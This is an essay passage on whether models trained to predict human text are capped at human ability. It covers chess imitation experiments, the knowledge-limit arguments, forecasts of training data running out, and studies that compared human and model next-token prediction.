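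The researchers estimated each version's strength from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three of its weaker settings. ChessFormer lost the game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the version trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the version trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. The version trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed that rating.

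By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450, as ChessFormer was, can expect to score about 93% against one rated 1000, the highest rating in its training data. A 1450 rating was slightly below the 2020 average on Lichess, so ChessFormer played like an ordinary player on the site after learning from some of its weakest.

Zhang and colleagues proved that plain sampling could not have done this in the simplest case. Suppose that *k* experts are equally likely to have answered any given question, and let *R* be the average score of an expert or a model. A perfect imitator's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, so its score is the average of their scores:

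$$R(\text{imitator})=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(\text{expert}_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

Under these assumptions, the skill version is a theorem, because an average can't exceed its largest value. A model can exceed the cap only if something changes its probabilities after training. Lowering the temperature does this, and ChessFormer beat its cap only at low temperatures.

The improvement came from a minority of moves. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move that the weakest ChessFormer might make. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. A weak player may play reasonably until one serious blunder decides the game, and if different players blunder in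 different places, a low temperature removes most of those blunders. A game has about 38 moves, so, much as in the invented job with 100 steps, a small gain per move can make a large difference to the result.

Zhang and colleagues argued that the third version failed because its training data wasn't diverse enough for averaging to help. In their account, a 1000-rated player is something like a 1500-rated player with added noise, but a 1500-rated player isn't a noisy 2000-rated one. They checked this by measuring how much the human moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. The moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in the games of players rated up to 1500, as the explanation requires.

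This support is reasonable but thin. There were only three datasets, and positions recur that often mainly in openings and endgames. After about move 16 most positions are unique, so there is no literal vote, and the network has to generalise from similar games. Both successful versions also reached ratings near 1500. That might be roughly the limit for a network of this size that can't see the board or look ahead, in which case more diverse games wouldn't have helped the third version much. A larger network trained on the same three sets of games would be a better test.

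Zhang and colleagues wrote that removing errors gives no evidence that a model could produce solutions "that a human expert would be incapable of devising". ChessFormer's advantage came from playing moves that its teachers often found but didn't play reliably.

### Matching every specialist at once

Another comment on the October 2022 post argued, without relying on averaging, that because human experts specialise, a system that matched each expert in that expert's own field would be far more capable than any one person. This would be true even if the system never combined the fields or generalised beyond them.

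Suppose there are ten fields with one specialist each, and every question has seven possible answers. The specialists are always right in their own field and guess blindly elsewhere. On a test that covers all ten fields equally, each specialist scores about 23%, with 10 points from knowledge and 13 from luck. If they write only about their own fields, a perfect imitator of their text gets everything right with plain sampling. The theorem about averages doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered every question. If the specialists write about all fields equally, plain sampling scores only about 23%, but a program that picks the most likely answer is still always right, because the blind guesses are spread evenly over the seven answers and the specialist's answer puts the correct one ahead.

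Some of the same researchers worked this out in a follow-up. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, proved that with two experts *a* and *b*, a perfect imitator that samples can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

Here *r* is how well an expert does on question *x*, and *g* is the share of the text about *x* that the expert wrote. So, on the whole, experts who do better on a question must also write more of the text about it. The same condition mattered in the earlier case, where who wrote about a question depended on the question.

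Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas on facts about made-up people and places, which the model couldn't have learned elsewhere. They simulated experts who each believed a mix of true and false claims, generated paragraphs from those beliefs, and trained GPT-2 on the result. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. About 20 of the experts can be expected to have any given fact right, while the others' errors are spread over many alternatives. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

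In another experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but had areas of expertise. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own areas. Abreu and colleagues presented this as the way to overcome shared misconceptions, which a majority vote can't correct.

They also asked questions that no single expert could answer. If one expert knows who wrote a song and another knows where that songwriter was born, a model that has learned from both might be able to say where the song's writer was born. They used a larger model for this task, with a billion parameters, and the task was much harder. The model knew nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. More varied wording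 raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact before answering, it got over 60%.

The experts in all these experiments were simulated, and in the first the experimenters made their errors independent, whereas real authors read each other and copy each other's mistakes. Abreu and colleagues also acknowledged that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model acquires a skill that none of its sources has.

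A defender of the skill version can accept the breadth argument and still keep most of their claim. An encyclopaedia covers more than any scholar knows, but few people would call it more intelligent than its contributors. The December 2020 question was presumably whether GPT-N could do better physics than physicists, and breadth alone wouldn't enable it to. Breadth matters more when one problem requires several specialities. For instance, few people know both cryptography and international law, and a model that matched a specialist in each could at least apply both to the same question.

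### The prediction and the chess results

According to the skill version, a model trained like GPT-3 would become as good at any task as the best people in its training text, and then stop improving. The two weaker ChessFormers are counterexamples. They learned only by predicting human games, without search or any reward for winning, and lowering the sampling temperature was enough to make them play better than everyone whose games they were trained on.

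These experiments refute the claim only for weak players who make scattered mistakes. None of them produced an imitator that beat the strong players it learned from, which is the case that matters for whether GPT-N could surpass the best humans. The shortfalls of Maia 1900 and the Go programs don't establish a ceiling for imitators of strong players either, because those systems hadn't yet matched the players they learned from.

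Finnveden's milder prediction holds up better. Averaging did lift models above the people they imitated, and it helped most where those people were erratic. He didn't specify what "vastly" means, so it's unclear how far the prediction has been confirmed. ChessFormer beat the players it learned from by 450 points, which is a huge margin over them but small on the scale of human chess. A model would clearly contradict the prediction if it learned only from strong players' games and then beat those players with moves that hardly any of them would consider. Choosing the most likely human move can't produce that result, however low the temperature.

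## The knowledge version: no text exists beyond what humans know

A program that always picks the most likely human answer can only give answers that people already give. According to the knowledge version of the imitation ceiling, a model is limited even before it chooses an answer, because no text exists from which it could learn what nobody knows.

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* grew out of a conversation at a housewarming party, where someone argued that a model trained to imitate humans couldn't surpass them, then changed their mind a few minutes later. The post reconstructs the reasoning in case other people share the assumption. According to this argument, knowing the genome of the next pandemic virus wouldn't help GPT-N predict any web page, because nobody knows that genome and no web page contains it. Similarly, GPT-N can predict the internet without being able to prove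 the hardest theorems in mathematics, because nobody can prove them and their proofs don't appear online.

The post treats the genome as missing knowledge and the proofs as a missing skill. The more important difference here is whether the answer can be derived from what is already written. The next virus depends on mutations that may not have happened yet, so nobody could work out its genome from existing books, however hard they thought. A proof follows from axioms printed in textbooks. A short program could list every valid proof in order of length and would eventually reach any theorem that has one, though usually not within the lifetime of the universe. "No human has written it down" is true of both, but an argument that works for one may fail for the other.

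### Text produced by people and the world

In reply, the post argues that a perfect predictor of internet text would have to model the whole process that produces the text. People are only part of that process, because what they write depends on the world they deal with. The post says it is better to imagine that the entire universe wrote the internet, and that humans are "the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard".

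Its example is a collection of published games between copies of Stockfish, which plays far better than any human. A person may have typed the games onto a web page but couldn't have chosen the moves. If a model with a human understanding of chess can narrow Stockfish's next move down to three equally likely candidates, its loss is log 3, or about 1.10, on every move. A model that could work out Stockfish's move would have a loss near zero. Memorising the games wouldn't achieve this on new ones, since most games soon reach unique positions. To get the lowest loss, GPT-N would have to learn chess at Stockfish's level.

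The post gives two definitions of "learning chess". Either some part of the network works as a chess engine, or someone could build a short and fast chess engine by consulting GPT-N. The second definition doesn't require looking inside the network, because the programmer would give GPT-N the opening moves of a game described as Stockfish against Stockfish, play the move it predicts, and repeat.

A model that predicts Stockfish's moves perfectly can play like Stockfish. But an engine can be as strong as Stockfish without predicting its moves perfectly, because two equally strong engines can prefer different moves. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero didn't need to predict human moves perfectly to match human strength.

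The post claims only that "humans wrote all the text on the internet" doesn't imply that GPT-N can't learn superhuman chess. That is correct, and it is enough to refute the original argument, which relied only on who wrote the text. The post doesn't claim that GPT-N would learn superhuman chess, and allows that the network's architecture may be incapable of it. Stockfish examines a huge number of positions before each move, while a network like GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation per token.

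A defender could weaken the claim slightly by counting the chess engine Stockfish as an author. The ceiling would then be the best source in the training text, whether human or machine. In a summary of the post that fits this reading, one commenter wrote that the training data can contain the outputs of processes with superhuman abilities, so models can exceed human performance. In 2022 such outputs didn't raise the ceiling much outside a few fields like chess, because few other subjects had a large body of published output from a machine that was better than every human.

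### Results that nobody knew in advance

Another commenter gave a better example, the results sections of scientific papers. Predicting the results would require modeling whatever the experiment was about, and if humans could do that, they wouldn't have needed to run the experiment. Falling back on "the best source" doesn't work here, because no human or machine knew the answer before the experiment.

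This could give a model knowledge that nobody has. Suppose that 1,000 published reports describe the same chemical reaction, and each gives the temperature and then says whether the reaction worked. Half of the reports are from above 60 degrees, where it worked 90% of the time, and the rest are from below 60 degrees, where it worked 10% of the time. Nobody has compared the reports, so nobody knows that temperature matters.

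A model that ignores the temperature has a loss of 0.69 on the word "worked" or "failed". A model that uses it has a loss of

$$-0.9\log 0.9 - 0.1\log 0.1 \approx 0.33$$

The results in a set of reports can together follow a rule that appears in none of them, because each author knew only one result. Training still favours a model that has picked up the rule. This is the clearest failure of the knowledge version, because it shows that text can be evidence for things its authors don't know.

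The example also shows how weak the incentive to learn a rule can be. Learning this one lowers the total loss by about 0.37 per report, or 370 over all 1,000 reports. Averaged over the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 trained on, that is about one billionth per token. A network with limited capacity can reduce its loss more in many other ways, such as by learning to spell. It would probably learn the rule only if it had already learned something more common, such as how heat generally affects reactions, that left little more to learn.

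Even a model that had learned the rule might never state it. If a user asked what the reaction depends on, a perfect imitator would answer as a chemist would, and chemists in this example don't know. To find the rule, the user would have to give the model many made-up reports with different temperatures and see where its predictions changed, or perhaps write a prompt that convincingly suggested an author who knew the rule. The knowledge version could therefore fairly describe a model's ordinary output even if it was wrong about the model's latent ability.

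### How far the reply goes

A third example from the comments was stock price records, where reaching zero loss would in principle take "insanely high levels of capability". But much of what moves tomorrow's share prices can't be inferred from today's text, and the loss from those factors is entropy, which training can't reduce.

The same applies to the virus. The post's claim that GPT-N must model "the entire causal process" is too strong, because a predictor only benefits from modelling the parts that its text gives evidence about. GPT-N might learn a lot about how viruses mutate from published genomes. It might then give the next pandemic virus a higher probability than a random sequence of letters, but it would have to give a similar probability to an enormous number of viruses that will never exist. GPT-N can learn things that nobody knows if they leave a pattern in the text, but the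 next virus's exact genome presumably doesn't, so the reply doesn't refute the genome example.

In September 2022 janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, made the same point in grander terms in the essay "Simulators". *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) quotes the essay's central remark, that the most that can be learned from a dataset is set by "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by" the sum of its examples, rather than by the most capable example. A commenter on the October post thought the two made the same point.

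To illustrate the remark, suppose a crowd of lost tourists each write down every turn of an aimless walk through a city, and none of them takes a sensible route to the station. A model that imitated any one tourist would wander too. But together the diaries record which streets connect, so someone who combined them could work out the shortest route to the station, even though none of the tourists took it. A model trained to continue the diaries wouldn't necessarily give good directions, however, and janus added that extracting the knowledge might not be trivial.

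People disagreed about that qualification. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* says janus "may be correct" but that it is unclear whether this leads directly to superintelligence. *The limit of language models*, a post exploring janus's idea, acknowledges that the diversity and comprehensiveness of the training text will limit what a model can do in practice, whatever its upper bound in principle.

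Another worry is that the reply would also imply that human brains have no limits, a conclusion nobody draws. A commenter on a later post, *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, points out that human brains have an equally open-ended task, since predicting everything a person might observe would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. The commenter mentions a friend who analysed Large Hadron Collider data for the Higgs boson paper, and whose brain had to model vast numbers of particle collisions. How much a predictor learns depends on the data it receives and how it is built, and the commenter attributes the difference between people and GPT to these factors rather than to the mathematics of the task.

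So the causal-process reply refutes a supposed proof but establishes little else. One commenter on the October post wrote that people who claim "GPT-8" can't exceed human capacity are technically wrong, but that they usually make the claim to argue that a scaled-up GPT-3 won't reach general intelligence. The commenter still expected at least some limits to the intelligence of a model trained only to predict text.

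### Regularities, prompts and truth

A philosophical form of the knowledge version also appeared in 2022. It is more careful than the housewarming version because it doesn't require the right answer to have been written down anywhere. The argument starts from compression. GPT-3 chooses from 50,257 tokens, so there are more possible texts of 18 tokens than there are atoms in the universe. No network can store a separate probability for each text, so a network has to find regularities from which it can work out the probabilities, and it loses some detail as a result.

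Two limits follow from this:

- Under the regularity limit, a model can't produce the right continuation unless right answers form a pattern in language from which it could learn a distribution over them.
- Under the priming limit, a model that has learned such a distribution still can't produce the right continuation unless the words of the prompt are enough to pick out the question and the task.

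A task that passes both conditions is, in the argument's vocabulary, a game that GPT can play.

Multiplication satisfies the regularity limit well. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, but the method fits on a page, and a network that learned it could multiply pairs of numbers it had never seen. (GPT-3 could do arithmetic with small numbers but not with large ones.) Programming is similar, and on this argument a model like Codex can write programs that nobody has written before. By contrast, no rule leads from a politician's name to their birthplace, so a model has to memorise each one.

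GPT-3 wrote that the British politician John Prescott was born in Hull, and it got his birth year slightly wrong. Prescott was born in Prestatyn in 1938, but he studied in Hull and later represented it in Parliament. The model had retained what kind of fact belongs at that point in a biography and which place often appears near Prescott's name, but not his birthplace or birth year.

The priming limit concerns what a prompt can specify. "When was Bernoulli born?" is ambiguous because several famous mathematicians had that name, but a longer prompt solves the problem. A question about the 2022 Winter Olympics is harder for a model trained in 2020, because the Games had not happened when its training text was written. GPT-3 also couldn't answer questions as itself, because its training text contained no description of GPT-3.

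The argument's main conclusion is that no text predictor of this kind could reliably tell the truth about the actual world, even with infinite training. The argument has three steps. First, facts have to be memorised one by one, so compression blurs them. Second, nothing in the training text reliably marks which statements are true of the real world, because novels, lies and mistakes are also written as if they were true. Third, for the same reason, no prompt can specify that the answer must be true of the real world. After "answer truthfully", the model may continue with what is true in a detective story. This result is called the modal limit. The argument also covers labelling the training text as factual or fictional, which is rejected because it would be impractical and would not prevent the blurring.

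The step about memory gives the weakest support to a claim about infinite training. Compression loses facts because a network is finite. A predictor that reached the minimum of the loss would reproduce Prescott's birthplace as often as the text does. This step explains GPT-3's mistakes well, but it describes a shortage of capacity and training, which larger models can reduce.

Later experiments count against the claim that a model can't separate true from false in its training text. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on simulated experts who were usually wrong, and labelled nothing as true or false. The model could still answer most questions correctly because the experts' errors were scattered. Some errors in real text are scattered too, since accurate statements about Prescott all describe the same man, while there are many ways to be wrong about him. A comment on the October post suggests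 that if a model's learning has different built-in tendencies from a human's, it may also fail to pick up mistakes that come from those human tendencies rather than from reality.

The argument still applies to errors that documents share, such as the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, because looking for agreement between documents will not expose a falsehood that most of them contain.

The claim about prompts is partly right, because putting the word "truthfully" in a prompt can't guarantee a true answer. But, as in the reply to the average-author version, a prompt can imitate the opening of an encyclopaedia article instead of a detective story. This doesn't make the answers reliably true, but it allows a much higher limit than the argument implies. The two harder examples of the priming limit also depend on when the model was trained. Training text collected after February 2022 can include coverage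 of the Winter Olympics, and later text contains plenty about GPT-3.

Later models are consistent with parts of the account. GPT-4, Claude 3 and others of their generation still did worse on the same kind of task when the right answer was an unlikely string of words. The account also included the claim that marking a text as true requires something outside the text. Further training on human ratings or checked answers provides this, so a truthful chatbot trained that way wouldn't contradict this part of the argument.

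### Running out of text

The phrase "no more text" can also refer to a shortage of training data, which has little to do with the knowledge version. In July 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist argued in a post called "chinchilla's wild implications" that training data would soon become the bottleneck for larger language models. DeepMind had found, in developing its Chinchilla model, that for a given amount of computing power, a network should learn from about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had used fewer than two. Under DeepMind's rule, a network of GPT-3's size should have had 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly twelve times as many as GPT-3 got, and larger networks would need more.

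In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tried to predict when training data would run short. They estimated how much text and how many images existed, then projected how fast training datasets would grow, once from the historical trend and once from the computing power developers were likely to have. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) gave a later estimate for the most important date.

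| Forecast made in | What would run out | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | High-quality text | 2024 |
| 2022 | Low-quality text | 2032 (historical trend) or 2040 (computing power) |
| 2022 | Images | 2046 (historical trend) or 2038 (computing power) |
| 2024 | Public human text good enough for training | 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032 |

The 2024 estimate is easy to reproduce roughly. The largest datasets then had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Ignoring the slow growth of the stock itself, a dataset takes

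$$\frac{\log(300/10)}{\log 2.4} \approx 3.9 \text{ years}$$

to catch up, which gives 2028. Because the datasets grow exponentially, large errors in the stock move the date by only a year or two.

The revision came from two findings about training. In 2022 the researchers had counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, assuming that good training data was roughly half web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. Later, carefully filtered web pages were found to be potentially better than curated collections, which multiplied the estimate by five. Developers could also train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the entire 2022 estimate. Datasets had soon reached that size, as the 2022 forecast predicted, but the good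 text had not run out.

The new date also depends on how developers train their models. Many prefer to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends, because the smaller model is cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculated that developers would use up the stock of text by 2027 if they overtrained by a factor of 5, and by 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) still gives 2028, or 2026 with heavy overtraining.

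A shortage of text would limit how much a model can learn from text, but that limit need not be at human level. At about 0.8 words per token, GPT-3 was trained on some 240 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 5,500 years to get through them. People reach human level on a tiny fraction of that text (with the help of eyes, hands and teachers), so the amount of text can't determine the level. Depending on how much a model learns from each token, it could run out of text while it is still worse than people or long after it has surpassed them.

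More text wouldn't remove the limit in the knowledge version either. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That would relieve the shortage of text, but if the typists wrote only what people already knew, their writing would add no information about the next virus.

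The forecasters also did not predict that progress would stop. In 2022 they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040 at about 20%, based on a poll of members of their own team. Epoch AI's later summary describes one way to continue, by making the network larger while the dataset stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that this could be worth up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains level off.

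Models can also write new training text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues found mixed evidence on training with such text, since models that train repeatedly on their own output can become more uniform and less realistic. It worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output. This is because unchecked text from a model contains no observations that the model didn't already have, whereas a check adds information about which attempts succeeded. In mathematics, that can be enough to go beyond what people have written, because new theorems can be proved from what is already known. Claims about the world have to be checked against the world, and Villalobos and colleagues thought that learning from real-world interaction would probably become necessary for models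 to surpass human knowledge of it.

### The predicted absence of new results

Taken literally, the knowledge version predicted that a base model would never produce a correct result absent from human writing. That was already doubtful in 2021, when Codex wrote working programs it hadn't copied. A model that has learned to multiply can also give products that nobody has written down. People who held this view presumably meant something more impressive, such as a new theorem or a new fact about nature, but they didn't say how new or important a result had to be.

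For theorems, little supports the prediction except the difficulty of proving them, because the axioms are in the training text. The prediction is also about base models, so new mathematics from models with further training, like the results reported in 2026, doesn't test it directly. For facts about nature, a fair test would be to train a base model on scientific papers up to some date and have it predict the results of experiments published afterwards. If the model did consistently better than specialists who had read the same papers, it would have learned something from human writing that the people who wrote it hadn't. It still couldn't predict the exact genome of the next pandemic virus, nor could any other reader of those papers.

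## Whether predicting text is harder than writing it

All three versions of the imitation ceiling depend on the assumption that a model can learn nothing more from next-token prediction once it writes as well as people do. The most ambitious reply is that predicting what someone will write is a different task from writing it, and often a harder one, so a model that wrote at human level could still reduce its loss. If reducing it takes intelligence, training will continue to reward intelligence past the human level.

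The reply holds only if lower loss requires more understanding and people's own loss is some way above the lowest possible. In 2020 the best-known advocate of the first claim was probably badly wrong about people's loss.

### The last bits

*The Scaling Hypothesis* describes a network's progress in bits per character. One bit is the loss from predicting a fair coin flip. It equals about 0.69 nats, the natural-logarithm unit used in the earlier examples.

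| What the network has learned | Loss, bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | about 5 |
| Which words exist, and some punctuation | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to appear together | just under 3 |
| How to write sentences that make sense | about 2 |
| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| To predict as well as a person | about 0.7 |

Gwern's numbers are only illustrative, and are based on small networks he had watched learn to predict text one character at a time. Their predictions improve quickly at first, then by tiny amounts. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a network that guesses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit. Because the sentence has 73 characters, learning how pronouns work improves the average by only 0.014 bits per character, although no human reader would miss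 a wrong pronoun. Gwern put subtler errors, such as calling a character dead ten sentences after calling him alive, at less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

He concluded that "the last bits are deepest". After a network has learned spelling, grammar and word associations, it still has to learn cause and effect, common sense, and how to keep track of a dozen dinner guests who are scheming against each other. He compared this to human decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug without dropping it, and people differ mainly in rare choices, one of which can put them in jail. He thought a model that predicted every text as well as a person does could replace people in any text-writing job.

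Gwern admitted that this argument had never convinced him before GPT-3. It sounded to him like a magic trick that turned some information theory and a human benchmark into intelligence. He thought that learning the deep regularities might take more text than exists or impossibly large networks, or that a network might spend all its capacity memorising surface facts. He changed his mind because GPT-3 kept improving with size.

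A model with the lowest possible loss must have understood whatever its text gives evidence about, but a fall in loss needn't come from understanding. A network can also lower its loss by a ten-thousandth of a bit by learning which writers prefer semicolons. The last row of the table is human performance, at 0.7, so the argument gives no reason to think that what a model learns below that level is deep.

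### The whole Earth or one internet poster

In the thread where frontier64 proposed the average-author version, one commenter took the argument to its limit, writing that GPT-N would eventually model the entire Earth that produced the internet. Well before that, the commenter wrote, it would invent new ways of psychoanalysing people to predict them better. The commenter thought it would surely have superhuman abilities and that the only difficulty would be accessing them.

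frontier64 answered that some network on the way from GPT-1 to GPT-N might already predict human text perfectly while falling far short of modelling the Earth. Such a network would "basically be a human internet poster". More text and more computing power would then produce the same network with a lot of wasted space. (frontier64 added that this understanding might be wrong.)

The argument wrongly equates the perfect predictor with a poster. Suppose two people post equally often on a forum. At a certain point in a sentence, one writes "tea" 90% of the time and "coffee" 10%, and the other does the reverse.

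| Predictor | Average loss |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the tea drinker | 1.20 |
| One that gives each word 50% | 0.69 |
| One that can tell from earlier text who is posting | 0.33 |

A perfect copy of a human is the worst predictor of the three. It would write exactly as that human does, but it would expect everyone else to write the same posts. Reaching 0.33 requires working out who is speaking, which neither poster has to do.

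frontier64 was right that the loss has a minimum and that a network at the minimum would gain nothing from further growth. The commenter's whole Earth is an exaggeration for the same reason that GPT-N can't predict the next virus: most of what happens on Earth leaves no usable trace in text. But the minimum belongs to something that can tell apart everyone who posts, and that is not a description of any internet poster.

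### Looking for the human level in 2020

Neither side in that dispute said how far people were from the minimum. In 2020 a LessWrong user had raised this question in *where is human level on text prediction*, asking where a human would fall on the GPT-3 paper's graphs of falling loss. The user suspected that predicting internet text as well as a person would require human-level general intelligence. If so, extending the graphs to the human level would give a date for such a machine.

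In a presentation on GPT-3, Steve Omohundro compared an estimated human perplexity of 12 with 35.8 for GPT-2 and 20.5 for GPT-3. However, the GPT scores came from Penn Tree Bank, while the human figure came from the 1 Billion Word benchmark, on which GPT-2 had scored about 42.

The human figure of 12 had a worse problem, because it came from an experiment in which nobody predicted anything. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced it to a 2017 paper by Shen and colleagues, in which people rated sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"). Shen and colleagues divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s, fitted a curve relating this ratio to perplexity for the language models of the time, and extended the curve a long way to the ratio for sentences written by people, about eight to one. One forum commenter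 pointed out that if the raters had never mistaken a human sentence for an inhuman one, the same method would have given people a perplexity of 1, as if they could foresee every word. The figure therefore measured how human people's writing looks, which the dispute needed to keep separate from prediction.

That left LAMBADA, the test of supplying a passage's last word. The losses below are the natural logarithms of the perplexities.

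| Predictor | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8.6 | 2.15 |
| GPT-3, passage alone (zero-shot) | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| GPT-3, after solved examples (few-shot) | 1.92 | 0.65 |
| Humans, according to OpenAI | 1–2 | 0–0.69 |

OpenAI gave no source for the human range. Gwern guessed that it came from how LAMBADA was built. The test's makers kept only passages whose last word human readers could supply, which favours humans. Even so, GPT-3 scored just inside the range when given solved examples.

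From these scraps, *The Scaling Hypothesis* ventured a best guess that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human, and then worked out what closing the gap would take. The GPT-3 paper had fitted a curve to the loss *L* of models trained with different amounts of computing power *C*:

$$L(C)=2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

The unit of *C* is the petaflop/s-day, a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73. If people have half that loss, or 0.86, a model needs

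$$C=\left(\frac{2.57}{0.86}\right)^{1/0.048}\approx 8.0\times10^{9}$$

to match them, about 2.2 million times as much as GPT-3 used. Gwern derived two dates from this. The computing power of the largest AI projects had been doubling every 3.4 months, and at that rate one of them would reach the target in 2027. Alternatively, if GPT-3 had cost $5 million, the human-level model would have cost around $10 trillion in 2020. The cost of a fixed level of performance was halving every 16 months, so by 2038 the price would be down to about $1 billion. He called the extrapolation irresponsible and thought 2027 a little unlikely.

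"Irresponsible" was fair, because the answer depends almost entirely on the guess that went in:

| If human loss is below GPT-3's by | Computing power needed, relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times |
| 25% | 400 times |
| 40% | about 40,000 times |
| 50% | 1.9 million times |

(The last row is lower than 2.2 million only because Gwern rounded half of 1.73 down to 0.86.) The "twice" also seems to come from comparing perplexities. Halving the perplexity subtracts 0.69 from the loss, which takes it from 1.73 to 1.04, a fall of 40% rather than 50%. That correction alone would cut the requirement to about 40,000 times and move the earlier date to about 2025. The curve is also flawed over such distances because it falls towards zero, while the loss on real text can't fall below the text's entropy.

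Another answer to the 2020 question put GPT-3 on the other side of the mark. It took the 1.73 as nats, converted it to bits, and divided by four, the average number of characters per token in the user's own tests:

$$\frac{1.73}{\ln 2 \times 4}\approx 0.62 \text{ bits per character}$$

The user compared this figure with a published lower bound for people of between 0.65 and 1.10, and concluded that GPT-3 was probably "well into the superhuman realm". The figure is also below the 0.7 that Gwern had used as the human level. But the result depends on the assumed token length, since an average of 3.5 characters per token would give 0.71, and the published bound was for printed texts rather than web pages. The user was right about the unit, though, which Gwern had overlooked elsewhere when he wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The 3.3 was in bits and the 1.73 was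 in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats was 2.3, so GPT-3 had cut it by about a quarter.

The participants also wrote down what each outcome would mean. Gwern's side held that matching people at prediction would require roughly human-level logic, causal reasoning and knowledge of the world, which GPT-3 plainly lacked. If GPT-3 still predicted as well as people, the theory was false, and a model could make up for missing common sense by memorising enough quotations and stock phrases. The user who had asked the question agreed, and added that in that case even GPT-6 and GPT-7 might have massive blind spots.

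### Measuring people directly

Two years later Shlegeris and colleagues, most of whom did the work at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, had people play the game. The 60 players, who were paid $30 an hour, were staff and advisers of the lab and members of a Facebook group. Each read a random passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and guessed the most likely next token. The website then showed the true token, and the player guessed the one after it.

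The players were right 29% of the time on average over 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, over roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

A top guess isn't what training rewards, so a second experiment estimated human perplexity. No one can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can say how much likelier one token is than another, and such ratios are enough. Let *r(x, y)* be how many times likelier a player thinks token *x* is than the true token *y*. Since the player's probabilities must add up to 1, the probability of the true token is

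$$h(y)=\frac{1}{\sum_x r(x,y)}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens, a player might think one wrong token is half as likely as the true one and the other a quarter as likely. Counting 1 for the true token, the ratios add up to 1.75, so the player gave the true token a probability of 1/1.75, or about 57%.

To avoid asking about the whole vocabulary, the researchers drew the rival tokens from GPT-2 small, because likely tokens make up most of the sum. They then corrected for how often each token would be drawn. But a player who thought GPT-2's tokens were as good as real text would answer 50% every time and reveal nothing. The researchers solved this with a scoring rule under which a player does best by reporting the ratio honestly. Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons on 120 passages. Their estimated perplexity was higher than GPT-2 small's, and the gap was much larger than the half-bit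 error that the researchers expected from sampling so few rivals.

This second result is less reliable than the first. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, they could choose from only 11 probabilities, and people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that the high perplexity partly reflects these problems. The first experiment avoids them, but its players didn't know how GPT-2 splits text into tokens, and the gap shrank considerably on tokens that were whole words. Memorised test passages probably don't explain the models' lead, since the GPT-Neo models did almost exactly as well on text outside their training set as on text inside it.

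One critic objected that the comparison was unfair to people, who had to read a screen and press buttons after a few hours' practice, while the models had trained on nothing but this task. That may well be true, and a person trained in token prediction from childhood might do much better, but the 2020 estimates were about people as they are. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues in which GPT-2 did better than people at predicting a podcast transcript. The pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, and GPT-2 was right 36% of the time.

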